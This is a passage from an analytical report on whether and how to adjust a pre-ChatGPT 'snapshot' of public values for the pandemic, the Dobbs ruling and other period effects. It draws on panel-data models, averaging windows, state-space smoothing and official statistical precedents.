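A builder who finds that an event changed people's answers still has to decide whether the change belongs in the snapshot. This is a question of principle, and the builder can't settle it just by finding out whether the change lasted. A lasting change could rest on false rumours, and a brief one could be what most people sincerely wanted in November 2022.

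### Returning to a baseline or moving to a new one

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of what happens when an adult gives a new answer to an old question. In the settled dispositions model, everyone has a personal baseline, formed mostly before adulthood, and events push their answers away from it only for a while. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change stays until something else moves it. If $y_{it}$ is the answer of person $i$ in interview $t$, and $v_{it}$ stands for the influences of the moment, the models are:

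$$\text{settled: } y_{it} = U_i + v_{it} \qquad\qquad \text{updating: } y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

The baseline $U_i$ has no date because it does not change.

Suppose a woman rates her trust in scientists at 8 out of 10 in 2018 and at 4 in 2020. If she has a settled disposition, the best guess for 2022 is 6, because either answer could have been the unusual one. If she is updating, the best guess is 4, and the earlier 8 no longer matters. Two interviews cannot separate the models, but a third can. Kiley and Vaisey put both predictions into one equation:

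$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \phi\beta\, y_{i2} + (1-\phi)\beta\, y_{i1}$$

Here $\phi$ is the weight of the second answer relative to the first. It is 0.5 if people return to their baselines and rises towards 1 if changes persist. $\beta$ measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and $\alpha$ is a constant, the same for everyone.

They applied the equation to 183 GSS questions that the same people answered three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the questions, about 40%. For most of the 183, $\phi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6, so the more recent answer was only slightly more informative than the older one.

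One question asked whether a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering around a baseline, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number could be about 37, because the expected 129 already includes half of the people who really changed, but that is still under 2% of the sample.

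The exceptions matter most for a snapshot. Confidence in the leaders of the executive branch had the highest $\phi$ of all. It was 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, but 0.57 in the 2010–2014 panel, when Obama was president throughout. People in the earlier panel had moved to a new answer because the question now referred to a different government. All six questions about gay rights also showed updating, at a time when leading politicians were changing sides on same-sex marriage.

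Vaisey and Kiley (2021) ran a second test in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, using a statistical model that takes all three answers into account instead of only predicting the last. The test covered the same 183 questions, counted separately for each of the three panels, which gives 536 sets of answers. The paper describes these as more than 500 questions. The settled model fitted better in 71% of the sets and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that the circumstances that produce lasting change are rare and seem confined to major public events.

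The second test supports the first method but adds no new respondents. Other data give similar results. Silber (2021) found the same general pattern, with even less updating, in a panel interviewed three months apart, though that leaves little time for change. *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint* (Nepaul and Stern, 2026) found that Americans' party and ideology were fairly stable, while their views on immigrants and government spending varied mainly because of temporary shocks.

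These results give a builder reason to assume, by default, that a person's new answer will revert to the old one. They also weaken evidence from panels with only two interviews, such as the one that recorded people's views on abortion in June and autumn 2022. But the assumption is least safe for major public events like those of 2020–2022. Dobbs gave people a new ruling to judge the Supreme Court by, and the pandemic gave them new experience of what scientists do, so they had good reason to make a lasting change in their answers about either. No question in Kiley and Vaisey's study showed lasting change in more than 5% of the sample, but the ten-point fall in Americans' confidence in scientists, which was still there in 2025, probably required lasting change in about one adult in ten.

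### When a whole public moves together

The test can miss a pulse or a step that raises or lowers the whole public's answers, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. If an event moves everyone's answer by two points in the same direction, the constant $\alpha$ absorbs the movement and $\phi$ doesn't change. The test can show whether people's positions change relative to one another, so an event that moves some people much more than others, as the pandemic did with Republicans' trust in scientists, should be easier to detect.

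*Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* (Tormos, 2012) provides the strongest evidence that whole generations can change their values. Inglehart had asked Europeans to choose their country's two most important goals from a list of four. People who chose order and stable prices counted as materialists, and people who chose free speech and more say in government counted as postmaterialists. Under his socialization hypothesis, postmaterialism should have spread mainly as younger generations replaced older ones.

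Tormos tested this with surveys from six countries between 1970 and 1999. His index was the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists, and its trend line rose by 26.8 points. He calculated that if no new generation had entered the population, the index would still have risen by 17 to 20.5 points, depending on how he treated the oldest generations, whose numbers were shrinking. Change within generations therefore accounted for 63% to 76% of the rise. *The Rhythm of Modernization* (Tormos, 2020) extends the argument to religion and morality, where many baby boomers also changed their views in later life.

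This result is weaker evidence about basic values than it looks, because one of the four goals was "fighting rising prices". People choose that goal more often when inflation is high, and inflation fell during the later part of the period, so some of the change may only reflect attitudes to current prices. Tormos regards lower inflation as part of a wider growth in prosperity that changed people's priorities, but the index can't separate that change from a reaction to current prices.

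Tormos's findings conflict less with Kiley and Vaisey's than the two studies' conclusions suggest. A generation's average can rise while its members keep their places relative to one another, and the rise Tormos found was less than one point a year on a 200-point index, which would barely show in a four-year panel. Because a snapshot freezes averages, movement of the whole public matters more than the order within it. A builder should therefore use repeated national or group averages to judge whether a change lasted, and use panels to check that it did not come from a change in who answered.

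Panels can't identify which individuals an event swayed, either. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change*, show that the same answers often fit conflicting accounts of who changed and by how much. An average rise of 0.1 could mean that half the public moved by 0.2 or that a tenth of it moved by 1. In simulations where they knew who had changed, their method found only 36% to 61% of those people, even when it was given the correct share of changers and size of change. A builder who tried to delete swayed respondents from a snapshot would therefore delete many of the wrong people.

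### The dilemma over data from after 2022

Government statisticians faced a similar problem when the pandemic hit their economic figures. Eurostat's *Guidance on time-series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* names three main ways to treat an unusual value at the end of a series. If $\omega$ is the size of the initial shock, $k$ counts the readings since then, and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1, the usual forms are:

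| Type | Effect at reading $k$ | In this report's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | $\omega$ at $k=0$, then nothing | Very short pulse |
| Transitory change | $\omega\delta^k$ | Pulse that fades gradually |
| Level shift | $\omega$ at every reading | Step |

At $k=0$ all three equal $\omega$. No calculation can tell them apart until later readings arrive.

Any survey taken after 30 November 2022 might reflect the influence of chatbots, so the proposal treats later surveys as suspect. But a builder who ignores them cannot tell whether a late change was temporary, and using them freely would mean the snapshot was no longer frozen at that date.

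The problem is less serious for the earlier events, because we can use data from before ChatGPT to classify many of the changes as lasting or temporary. Those data show that Republicans' confidence in scientists had levelled off and that support for Black Lives Matter had fallen back. The invasion of Ukraine and the Dobbs ruling were too recent for the data to show whether their effects would last.

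A compromise is to use later surveys to classify a change as a step or a pulse, but never to set the level recorded in the snapshot. For example, surveys from 2025 help show that the fall in Republicans' confidence in scientists was a step, but the builder still uses the figure from September 2022. If a change was a pulse, the builder uses a reading from before the event.

AI influence could still lead the builder to mislabel a change. If chatbots had persuaded people to trust scientists again, a drop in trust that would otherwise have lasted would look like a pulse instead of a step. But the builder only chooses between two figures that predate ChatGPT, so no figure in the snapshot would reflect opinions formed with a chatbot. The error also can't exceed the difference between the two figures. In Gallup's series on legal abortion, they are 45% from 2021 and 53% from May 2022, so the wrong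 label would shift the result by at most eight points.

Surveys from 2023 had less time to absorb AI influence than those from 2025, but they also allow less time for a slow, temporary change to fade. If surveys from both years support the same conclusion about a change, AI influence is an unlikely explanation for it. If they don't, the builder should call the change unclear. A builder who thinks even this use of later surveys breaks the freeze can label every late change "unknown", but would then freeze some figures without knowing whether they describe a passing mood. Using the later surveys to label changes seems better, because it gives critics labels they can check.

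### Whether a lasting change belongs in the snapshot

The simplest argument for keeping every change is that these were the public's values on the chosen date. Any other date would have events of its own. Moving the date to 2019 would avoid the pandemic but measure Americans in the third year of Trump's first term, and Kiley and Vaisey's data span a severe recession. Subtracting the effects of the pandemic, Dobbs and the war would produce the opinions of a public that never existed, and nobody could check the result by asking its members.

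This last point is a weaker objection to using an earlier survey, because the Americans who answered Gallup in 2021 did exist. But combining their views on abortion with 2022 views on taxes or schools still produces a set of answers that the public never gave at one time.

One argument for removing some changes is that advocates chose November 2022 because ChatGPT appeared then, not because it was a good time to ask people what they valued. By the same reasoning, they would have chosen April 2020, during the first lockdowns, if ChatGPT had appeared then. People may also reject answers they gave while alarmed once they are calm. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which temporary states such as hunger and arousal alter people's impatience and their judgment of risks. They want changes in values to be endorsed on reflection, based on sound knowledge, and kept within limits that guard against manipulation.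 Freezing the values of an alarmed public would fail the first condition if people later disowned their answers, and it would risk the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

Alarm can also be warranted, since a person who becomes frightened of an epidemic may be seeing a danger that they had wrongly ignored. Whether a new preference should count depends on how the change came about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes that come from learning, reflection, deliberate choice, drift, or adaptation to circumstances, including oppressive ones. Learning or reasoning leaves a person's preferences better informed, and an AI system could reasonably follow what people would want if they knew more. Drift or adaptation only makes preferences different, and when the change was drift, there is no comparable reason to favour the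 new preference over the old one.

Republicans' loss of confidence in scientists is a hard case for this distinction. On one account, they learned from seeing official advice change and from living under rules that some of them came to think unjustified, and so lowered their opinion of the experts behind those rules. On the other, they followed politicians who had turned against scientists, and would have done so whatever the scientists did. The first account favours keeping the 2022 figure, and the second gives a reason to prefer the 2019 figure.

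The surveys recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. The change lasted, but that doesn't show that people learned something, because Kiley and Vaisey use "updating" for any move to a new baseline, whether or not better information caused it. During 2020 the share with a great deal of confidence in scientists rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. If both parties had simply been learning from the same facts about scientists, they should have moved in the same direction, so at least one party was probably responding to something else. But the comparison doesn't show which party, and the two may also have had different experiences of the pandemic. A builder who called the Republican change drift and the Democratic one learning would be adding a political judgment to the data.

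The distinction between legitimate and illegitimate changes is therefore sound as philosophy but unreliable as a filter for survey answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that it is not obvious how to draw it. They propose to stop using preferences as the target rather than correct the record of them. AI systems would instead follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A snapshot is less useful to a builder who accepts that argument, but anyone who rejects it still needs a way to treat the changes.

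### How exclusions let a builder choose the result

Two builders could produce different snapshots from the same surveys. The first keeps the rise in support for legal abortion, on the grounds that people had learned what bans would mean, but removes the rise in the share wanting less immigration as a reaction against the president of the day. The result is 53% for legal abortion and 28% for less immigration. The second removes the abortion rise as alarm at a leaked document but keeps the immigration rise as a response to conditions at the border, which gives 45% and 38%. Each exclusion has a respectable reason, but each builder ends up with a public closer to one party's position.

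A builder who can keep or correct each of ten such questions has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible snapshots to choose from. The choice of baseline can also decide a result. For example, national confidence in scientists in 2022 looks low compared with 2019 but not with 2016.

A rule that the builder publishes before calculating anything would remove most of this freedom. One workable version has four steps:

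1. List every question, the survey that supplies it, and the events with their dates.
2. For each question, take the last reading before the event ($B$), the last reading before 30 November 2022 ($S$), and one reading a year from 2023 to 2025 ($L$), all from the same survey with the same method.
3. If chance could easily explain the difference between $B$ and $S$, freeze $S$ and stop. Otherwise calculate how much of the change remained at each later reading, $r = (L-B)/(S-B)$.
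4. If every $r$ is at least two-thirds, call the change a step and freeze $S$. If every $r$ is at most one-third, call it a pulse, freeze $B$ and store $S$ beside it. In all other cases, including those where a reading is missing or the method changed, freeze $S$ with a warning and store $B$ beside it.

The table applies the last two steps to four American series from Pew and Gallup.

| Question | $B$ | $S$ | $L$ in 2023, 2024, 2025 | Share of change remaining | Verdict |
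|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans with at least fair confidence in scientists | 82% | 63% | 61%, 66%, 65% | 111%, 84%, 89% | Step |
| Abortion legal in all or most circumstances | 45% | 53% | 47%, 51%, 49% | 25%, 75%, 50% | Unclear |
| Less immigration | 28% | 38% | 41%, 55%, 30% | 130%, 270%, 20% | Unclear |
| At least fair confidence in elected officials | 36% | 28% | 25%, 33%, 27% | 138%, 38%, 113% | Unclear |

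The immigration row shows why all the later readings have to agree. Their average is 42%, which would have counted as a step even though four-fifths of the change had reversed by 2025. The rule doesn't replace the 2022 figure in any of the four rows. It mostly adds warnings, and the two builders above would have to publish the same numbers.

The rule selects changes by how long they lasted, regardless of whether they were wise. It will therefore keep a lasting change that came from misinformation and discard a sensible one that soon faded. Its advantage is that people who disagree about politics can still check how long a change lasted, whereas they would probably disagree about which side had been learning.

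Official statistics offer a precedent for labelling a shock without erasing it. According to Scoop's *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*, New Zealand's statisticians marked the June 2020 quarter as an outlier in the series the pandemic affected. They assigned the disruption to the irregular part of each series so it would not distort their estimate of the normal seasonal pattern.

Anyone who writes such a rule now can look up the figures first, and could pick thresholds that give a favoured result. A builder can reduce this risk by using older events to set the thresholds. For example, the share of Americans wanting less immigration rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 47% of that rise remained the following June. Applying the same thresholds to every question also helps, because changing them to get a favoured result on one question may produce an unwanted result on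 another.

The last table applies the same approach to each event, using the rule for unclear cases where the evidence doesn't allow the full calculation.

| Event | Shape | Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 pandemic | Step in Republicans' trust in scientists; most other changes small or over by 2022 | Strong for US trust, good for German basic values, uncertain for Japan | Keep the 2022 figures, store them by party, and add a warning for Japan |
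| Hostility between US parties | Long trend that may have levelled off | Strong on direction, but the main series has no 2022 reading | Keep, with no correction for a supposed peak |
| Change of US president, January 2021 | Swing that reverses when power changes hands | Strong for immigration and for views of the country's direction | Keep with a warning, and record who governed |
| Killing of George Floyd, May 2020 | Pulse in support for Black Lives Matter, mostly over by September 2020 | Good on the fall, but no reading just before the event | Nothing to remove; do not fill gaps with June 2020 data |
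| Dobbs ruling, June 2022 | Small rise in support for legal abortion, partly an older trend; large fall in support for the Court | Mixed on abortion, strong on the Court's fall, divided on its recovery | Keep with a warning, and store the 2021 figures beside those from 2022 |
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Short, small rise in political trust; large rise in German support for military spending that lasted at least until October | Good for parts of Europe, very thin elsewhere | Keep, add a warning to defence questions, and list the effect as unknown where no survey covers it |

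## Averaging over several years, and the alternatives

To avoid judging each change separately, a builder could try averaging the answers from a span of several years, called the window, so that no single year counts for much. Averaging reduces the effect of a brief disturbance, but it also blurs lasting changes and makes the snapshot reflect older views than its date suggests.

### What a five-year window does to each kind of change

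The table applies a window from 2018 to 2022 to four invented series, each giving the share of people who agree with some statement.

| Mark | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse of 6 points in one year | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 46% | 41.2% |
| Step down of 10 points | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Trend of 2 points a year | 40% | 42% | 44% | 46% | 48% | 44% |
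| Mode effect of 5 points, with opinion steady at 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 45% | 45% | 42% |

Averaging over five years works well on a one-year pulse, reducing it from 6 points to 1.2. But the pandemic covered three of the five years, and a pulse that raised answers by 6 points in each year from 2020 to 2022 would still add 3.6 points to the average.

With the step, the average is 46%, which shows a fall of 4 points instead of 10. That is too low for 2019 and too high for 2022, and the actual figure was never 46% in between. The same thing happens with real data. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists averaged 72% over 2019–2022, but none of Pew's readings from 2019 to 2025 was between 66% and 77%.

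A multi-year average normally catches up with a permanent change. The National Research Council's *Using the American Community Survey* (2007) gives the example of a poverty rate that rises permanently from 10% to 13% in year 6. The three-year average is 11% in that year, 12% in the next and 13% in year 8. An average that has to end in 2022 never catches up with a change that began in 2021 or 2022.

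With the trend, the average equals the figure for 2020, the middle of the window. If opinion moves by $v$ points a year, an average of $n$ yearly readings lags behind the last one by $v(n-1)/2$ points. A ten-year window ending in 2022 therefore gives roughly the level of opinion at the end of 2017.

The fall in error from 5 points to 2 in the last row may not be an improvement, because the average mixes two methods of measurement. The builder can't tell how much of the figure comes from each method unless the mode effect is already known. If the new method was more accurate, averaging makes the figure less accurate.

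The average also doesn't show which of these cases produced it. As the National Research Council points out, a five-year poverty rate of 10% could come from a constant rate, a rise from 7% to 13%, a fall from 13% to 7%, or a rise followed by a fall. A builder who publishes an average should publish the yearly figures with it.

The result also depends on whether the builder averages the yearly percentages or pools all the respondents. Suppose four surveys of 1,000 people each find 40% agreement and a fifth, of 4,000 people, finds 50%. The average of the percentages is 42%, but pooling gives 45%, because half of all respondents come from the fifth survey. The difference can matter in official data too. Nagaraja and McElroy (2015), in *On the interpretation of multi-year estimates of the American Community Survey*, found that treating a pooled figure as a simple average typically gave misleading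 margins of error, and they warn against reading a pooled figure as an estimate for the middle or final year.

### How persistence limits the benefit

Suppose each year's answers differ from a fixed long-run level by a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that shocks fade gradually. If the correlation between shocks one year apart is $\varphi$, the correlation between shocks $k$ years apart is $\varphi^k$. With $\varphi = 0.5$, a 6-point shock is expected to shrink to 3 points after one year and 1.5 after two.

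To find the variance of an $n$-year average, add up the variances of the $n$ shocks and the covariances between them, then divide by $n^2$. There are $n-k$ pairs of years that are $k$ years apart, and each pair counts twice, so the result is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\varphi^k\right]$$

*T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) derives an equivalent formula without the sum. If shocks vanish within a year, $\varphi$ is 0, the bracket equals 1, and averaging over five years cuts the variance to a fifth. The table shows how much averaging reduces the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

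| Window | $\varphi = 0$ | $\varphi = 0.5$ | $\varphi = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 42% | 22% | 4% |
| 5 years | 55% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 years | 68% | 49% | 15% |

Averaging thus reduces error most when the shocks would soon have faded anyway. At $\varphi = 0.9$, even a ten-year window removes only 15% of the typical error. A permanent step corresponds to $\varphi = 1$, where the bracket equals $n$ and averaging removes none of the error.

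This can also be expressed as an effective sample size, which is the number of readings divided by the bracketed term in the formula. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) uses this measure to judge simulations of fluid flow. Five yearly surveys are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones at $\varphi = 0.5$, and only 1.2 at $\varphi = 0.9$.

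A builder seldom knows $\varphi$. Ten yearly readings are too few to estimate it well, and a trend in those readings can look like persistence. The value of $\varphi$ also differs between questions, so no single window can suit them all. Most of the surge in support for Black Lives Matter faded within months, while Republicans' loss of confidence in scientists has lasted for years.

### Why more respondents do not help

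Surveying more people reduces sampling error, the chance difference between the people interviewed and the whole public. It does not reduce a period effect, because the event has already changed the opinions of the public being sampled.

If each survey has sampling variance $s^2$, averaging $n$ surveys adds $s^2/n$ to the variance above. Suppose shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points and $\varphi$ is 0.5. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents a year and opinion near 50%, a five-year average has a typical error of about 2.1 points. With 100,000 respondents a year, the error is still 2.0 points.

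Statistical agencies average over several years mainly to reduce sampling error for small places. The American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million addresses a year, combines five years of answers for small towns because a single year includes too few of their residents. This is less necessary for a national survey of values.

### Three Gallup series through four windows

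Gallup's May polls provide yearly figures for testing averaging windows. From 2013 to 2022, the yearly share of Americans who thought abortion should be legal in all or most circumstances was 39%, 39%, 42%, 41%, 42%, 43%, 38%, 43%, 45% and 53%. The table averages this series and two others over windows ending in 2022, and compares the results with each series' average for 2023–2026.

| Window ending in 2022 | Abortion legal in all or most circumstances | Same-sex marriages should be legally valid | Gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable |
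|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53% | 71% | 71% |
| 3 years | 47.0% | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| 5 years | 44.4% | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| 10 years | 42.5% | 63.1% | 63.9% |
| Later average, 2023–2026 | 48.8% | 68.3% | 63.5% |

The three-year window comes closest to later opinion on abortion, the five-year window on same-sex marriage, and the ten-year window on gay and lesbian relations. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Gallup's four-point margin of error for a single poll shrinks to roughly two points for a five-year average. But the one-year figure for gay and lesbian relations is more than seven points above later opinion, and the ten-year figure for abortion is six points below it.

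The ten-year window did well because its old readings happened to match the level opinion fell back to, so its success does not show that it removed a temporary disturbance. Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose by about 1.3 points a year from 2013 to 2022, then dropped from 71% to 64% in a single year. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that the long movement towards more permissive views has largely levelled off or reversed. If that movement had continued, the ten-year window would have been the worst of the four.

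Later opinion is also an imperfect test, because the snapshot is meant to describe the public of 2022, whose views may really have changed afterwards. A builder also cannot use later surveys to choose which years to average for each question, because those surveys must not set the snapshot's level.

Moving the window by a year is a poor test of whether the average is reliable. For abortion, the 2017–2021 average is 42.2%, only 2.2 points below the 2018–2022 average. The two windows share four years, so the difference is a fifth of the gap between the 2017 and 2022 readings. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Period Estimates in the American Community Survey* advises against comparing overlapping periods for this reason.

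### A window that can only reach back

A statistician who wants a smoothed figure for 2022 would normally average years on both sides of it, such as 2020 to 2024. A steady trend then doesn't bias the average, because the differences before and after 2022 cancel out. The snapshot can't include years after its cutoff, so a longer window always makes the result older.

A backward window does have one use, which is to make the average less dependent on a single president. Answers about the country's direction swing when the presidency changes hands, and a window from 2019 to 2022 includes two years under Trump and two under Biden.

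Many surveys of values run too rarely to provide more than a few readings in an averaging window. A five-year window usually contains two or three readings from the European Social Survey and only one from the World Values Survey, which averaging leaves unchanged.

At $\varphi = 0.5$, averaging three surveys taken two years apart reduces the standard deviation by 32%, almost as much as averaging five yearly ones, because less of each shock carries over between surveys that are further apart. A bigger problem than the gaps is that three surveys can't show whether a change in the last one is temporary (a pulse) or lasting (a step). The General Social Survey also changed its methods after its 2018 round, so two-thirds of an average of the 2018, 2021 and 2022 rounds would come from after the change.

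### How official statisticians treated 2020

Government agencies had to decide in 2020 whether to combine a very unusual year with ordinary ones, and they chose different solutions.

The Census Bureau included 2020 in its five-year American Community Survey figures but did not publish the standard one-year figures for 2020. PRB's *Capturing COVID's Impact on the American Community Survey Across Counties* (2022) reports that completed interviews fell from 2.1 million in 2019 to 1.4 million in 2020. Respondents were also better educated, richer and more often married than in earlier years, so the sample was less representative despite its size.

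To correct the 2020 data, the bureau reweighted it using administrative records, commercial data and the census, then combined it with the data from 2016 to 2019. Researchers can use part of this method for a survey of values, but no government register shows how devout or trusting the people who didn't respond were.

Averaging over several years dilutes a sudden change. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Our Commitment to Quality*, the share of workers who worked from home was 4.4% in 2011–2015 and 7.3% in 2016–2020. The mass move to working from home affected only one year of the second period. The bureau says its five-year figures are not designed to measure rapid change, and anyone who took 7.3% as the figure for 2020 would miss most of the increase.

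The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which measures Americans' health, instead ended its data period when the pandemic began. The pandemic stopped its 2019–2020 round after interviewers had finished 18 of 30 planned areas, too few to represent the country. Statisticians merged the data from these areas with the complete 2017–2018 round into one file ending in March 2020. CDC's *Overview of Pre–COVID-19 Pandemic Sample (NHANES 2017–March 2020)* tells users not to separate the two parts and to be careful with trends for particular groups. The file gives a clear pre-pandemic baseline, but it can't show what changed afterwards.

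The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US health agency, refused to combine its 2020 data with data from other years. Its interviews were entirely in person in 2019, but most participants in the last quarter of 2020 answered on the web. SAMHSA explains in *Why can't 2020 data be pooled with data from other years?* that the effect of answering on the web instead of in person differed between groups and between questions, so weighting can't correct for it. SAMHSA's decision is the closest precedent for the General Social Survey, and it counts against averaging the rounds before and after the change of method as if they were one series.

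### Baselines that someone has to choose

Some builders would drop the unusual years and average the rest. Two disputes over other kinds of baseline show that this choice can have large consequences.

Under CORSIA, airlines offset growth in carbon emissions from international flights. Countries first set the scheme's baseline at the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. The trade group Airlines for America (2020) says the second year was meant to absorb small disruptions, such as a volcanic eruption closing one region's airspace. Then the pandemic grounded most flights. If emissions had halved in 2020, the average would have been a quarter below the 2019 level of 580 million tonnes, and airlines would have had to offset far more.

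The UN's aviation agency switched to a baseline of 2019 alone, and the airline association IATA (2020) welcomed the decision. GreenAir News reports that the industry had lobbied for the change, while environmental groups wanted to return to the original baseline. Both positions can be defended, since 2020 was abnormal but the agreed rule included it. Each side also preferred the baseline that served its own aims. Advocates on abortion or immigration would have similar reasons to favour particular years in a snapshot.

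The other dispute concerns excess deaths in Britain, meaning deaths above the number statisticians would expect. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used to compare each year with a recent five-year average. As ONS's *Excess deaths* (2024) explains, it left 2020 out of later averages, so the baseline for 2022 came from 2016–2019 and 2021. It has since adopted a new method. Research Live's *UK introduces new methodology to estimate excess deaths* reports 10,994 excess deaths for 2023 under the new method, 20,448 fewer than under the old one. The methods differ in more than their choice of years, so that choice may not explain the whole gap.

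Critics also found the new baseline hard to interpret. Actuaries Institute's *Excess Mortality* notes that the 2024 baseline draws on two years before the pandemic and four during it, excluding the two worst waves. The Australian institute asks whether a year with no excess deaths would then be good or bad. According to UK Statistics Authority's *EAP216 Excess mortality options* (2024), the method put expected deaths in England and Wales at 444,865 for the first 38 weeks of 2024, slightly more than the number registered in the same weeks of 2020. The paper considers the low number of excess deaths broadly reasonable, because age-adjusted death rates were low. But a snapshot of public values that combined 2018, 2019 and selected months of the pandemic would be just as hard to describe.

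### From excluding the pandemic to modelling it

British actuaries excluded pandemic data for several years and then gave up the practice. The Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI) publishes the model that many UK pension schemes and insurers use to project death rates. At first it gave no weight to data from 2020 and 2021. Death rates in 2022 were closer to normal but still high. CMI (2023) explained that data from that year might help predict future death rates, so the model gave 2022 a 25% weight. The new version's estimates of life expectancy at age 65 were about seven months lower for men and six months lower for women than the previous version's.

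Partial weights proved hard to understand. For the next version, the CMI proposed a weight of 10% for 2022 and 2023. Actuarial Post's *CMI consults on annual update to Mortality Projections Model* reports that this weight moved the projection nearly halfway from ignoring those years to counting them fully. *Losing weights*, by Barnett Waddingham, a consultancy that helped the CMI with its analysis, describes unease about how subjective the weights were.

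In 2025 the CMI began giving every year full weight and adding an "overlay", a separate term for the pandemic's effect. The overlay raises death rates by about 12% in 2020 and halves each year, to 6% in 2021 and less than 1% by 2024. The method treats whatever remains as the underlying trend. CMI (2026) kept this method in its latest version.

The overlay is a gradually fading pulse, and its main weakness is that someone must choose how quickly it fades. Barnett Waddingham notes that halving every nine months would also have been reasonable, and would have lowered life expectancy at older ages by about 0.5%. Dutch actuaries in effect use about 2.4 years. The same shape also does not suit every country. CMI (2025) found that the British pattern fits data on American men poorly, because their excess deaths were about as high in 2021 as in 2020.

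Building such an overlay for opinions would be harder. Actuaries have a death rate for every year and age, and the CMI waited until 2025, when it understood the pandemic's effect better. A survey of values may have only three readings, and the builder couldn't use readings from after the snapshot's cutoff to estimate the part that fades.

### Smoothing with a statistical model

State-space models are a more general version of the same idea. They treat each survey result $y_t$ as the public's true opinion $\theta_t$ plus an error $e_t$, and let the true opinion move from one reading to the next by an amount $\eta_t$:

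$$y_t = \theta_t + e_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

The model estimates $\theta_t$ by moving its previous estimate part of the way towards the new reading. The more opinion usually moves compared with the size of the errors, the further the estimate moves. Over a long series, this gives earlier years progressively less weight.

The National Research Council gives an example of such weights for a five-year window: 0.06, 0.08, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.47, with the largest for the latest year. The weighted average retains 47% of a pulse in the final year, compared with 20% under equal weights, but it captures 72% of a step that began a year earlier, compared with 40%. Its sampling variance is 56% higher than under equal weights. For Gallup's series on legal abortion, the weights give 47.8%, within a point of the later average. For gay and lesbian relations, they give 68.9%, more than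 five points above the later average.

It is difficult to make a model separate the changes worth keeping from the rest, and Breidt (2007), in *Alternatives to the Multiyear Period Estimation Strategy for the American Community Survey*, shows why. Any method that borrows from earlier years can make an arbitrarily large error in estimating the current level if opinion moves far enough. Only using the latest reading alone limits the worst case. Breidt calls that choice very conservative, and it leaves in all of the reading's sampling error. A real but temporary change also counts as part of $\theta_t$ in the equations, because the public did think that at the time. Removing it requires another term, like the actuaries' overlay, with its own assumption about how quickly opinions recover.

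With enough data, a model can do more than an average. The Dutch Labour Force Survey lost its face-to-face interviews in 2020, just as the lockdown changed employment. Statisticians had to separate a real shock from a mode effect that began at the same time, a problem that also affects the General Social Survey. *Estimating monthly Labour Force Figures during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Netherlands* (van den Brakel, Souren and Krieg, 2021) describes a model that separates the two. But the model relies on a survey that produces figures every month, returns to the same households and combines web, phone and home interviews.

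Norway's statisticians had additional data to draw on when they redesigned their own labour survey in 2021. *Structural break in the Norwegian LFS due to the 2021 redesign* describes a model that uses a parallel run of the old and new designs and other data closely related to employment. The model also allows for larger movements during the pandemic than in normal times. Surveys of values rarely have a parallel run or closely related data. With only a few readings, two or more years apart, the estimates from a state-space model depend mostly on the modeller's assumptions.

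### What each alternative costs

The table applies the main options to Gallup's question on legal abortion.

| Approach | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 53% | Keeps any pulse, and the full sampling error of one poll |
| Equal average, 2018–2022 | 44.4% | Records only part of a late step, and lags behind a trend |
| Average with more weight on recent years | 47.8% | Depends on an assumption about how fast opinion moves |
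| Drop 2020–2022, average 2018–2019 | 40.5% | Loses every change since 2019, lasting or not |
| Drop the question | None | The snapshot has no answer on abortion |
| Publish a range from the four windows | 42.5–53% | Gives no single figure |

These results span more than 12 points, although they all come from the same series of polls. A builder therefore has to choose the method before seeing the figures, and the same applies to deciding which events to exclude.

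Dropping years has the largest hidden drawback, because it means treating everything that happened from 2020 to 2022 as a disturbance, including what people learned. It would put Republicans' confidence in scientists at about 82%, far above every reading since late 2021. It also means treating 2018 and 2019 as normal, although Gallup's 38% for abortion in 2019 was the lowest in the ten years.

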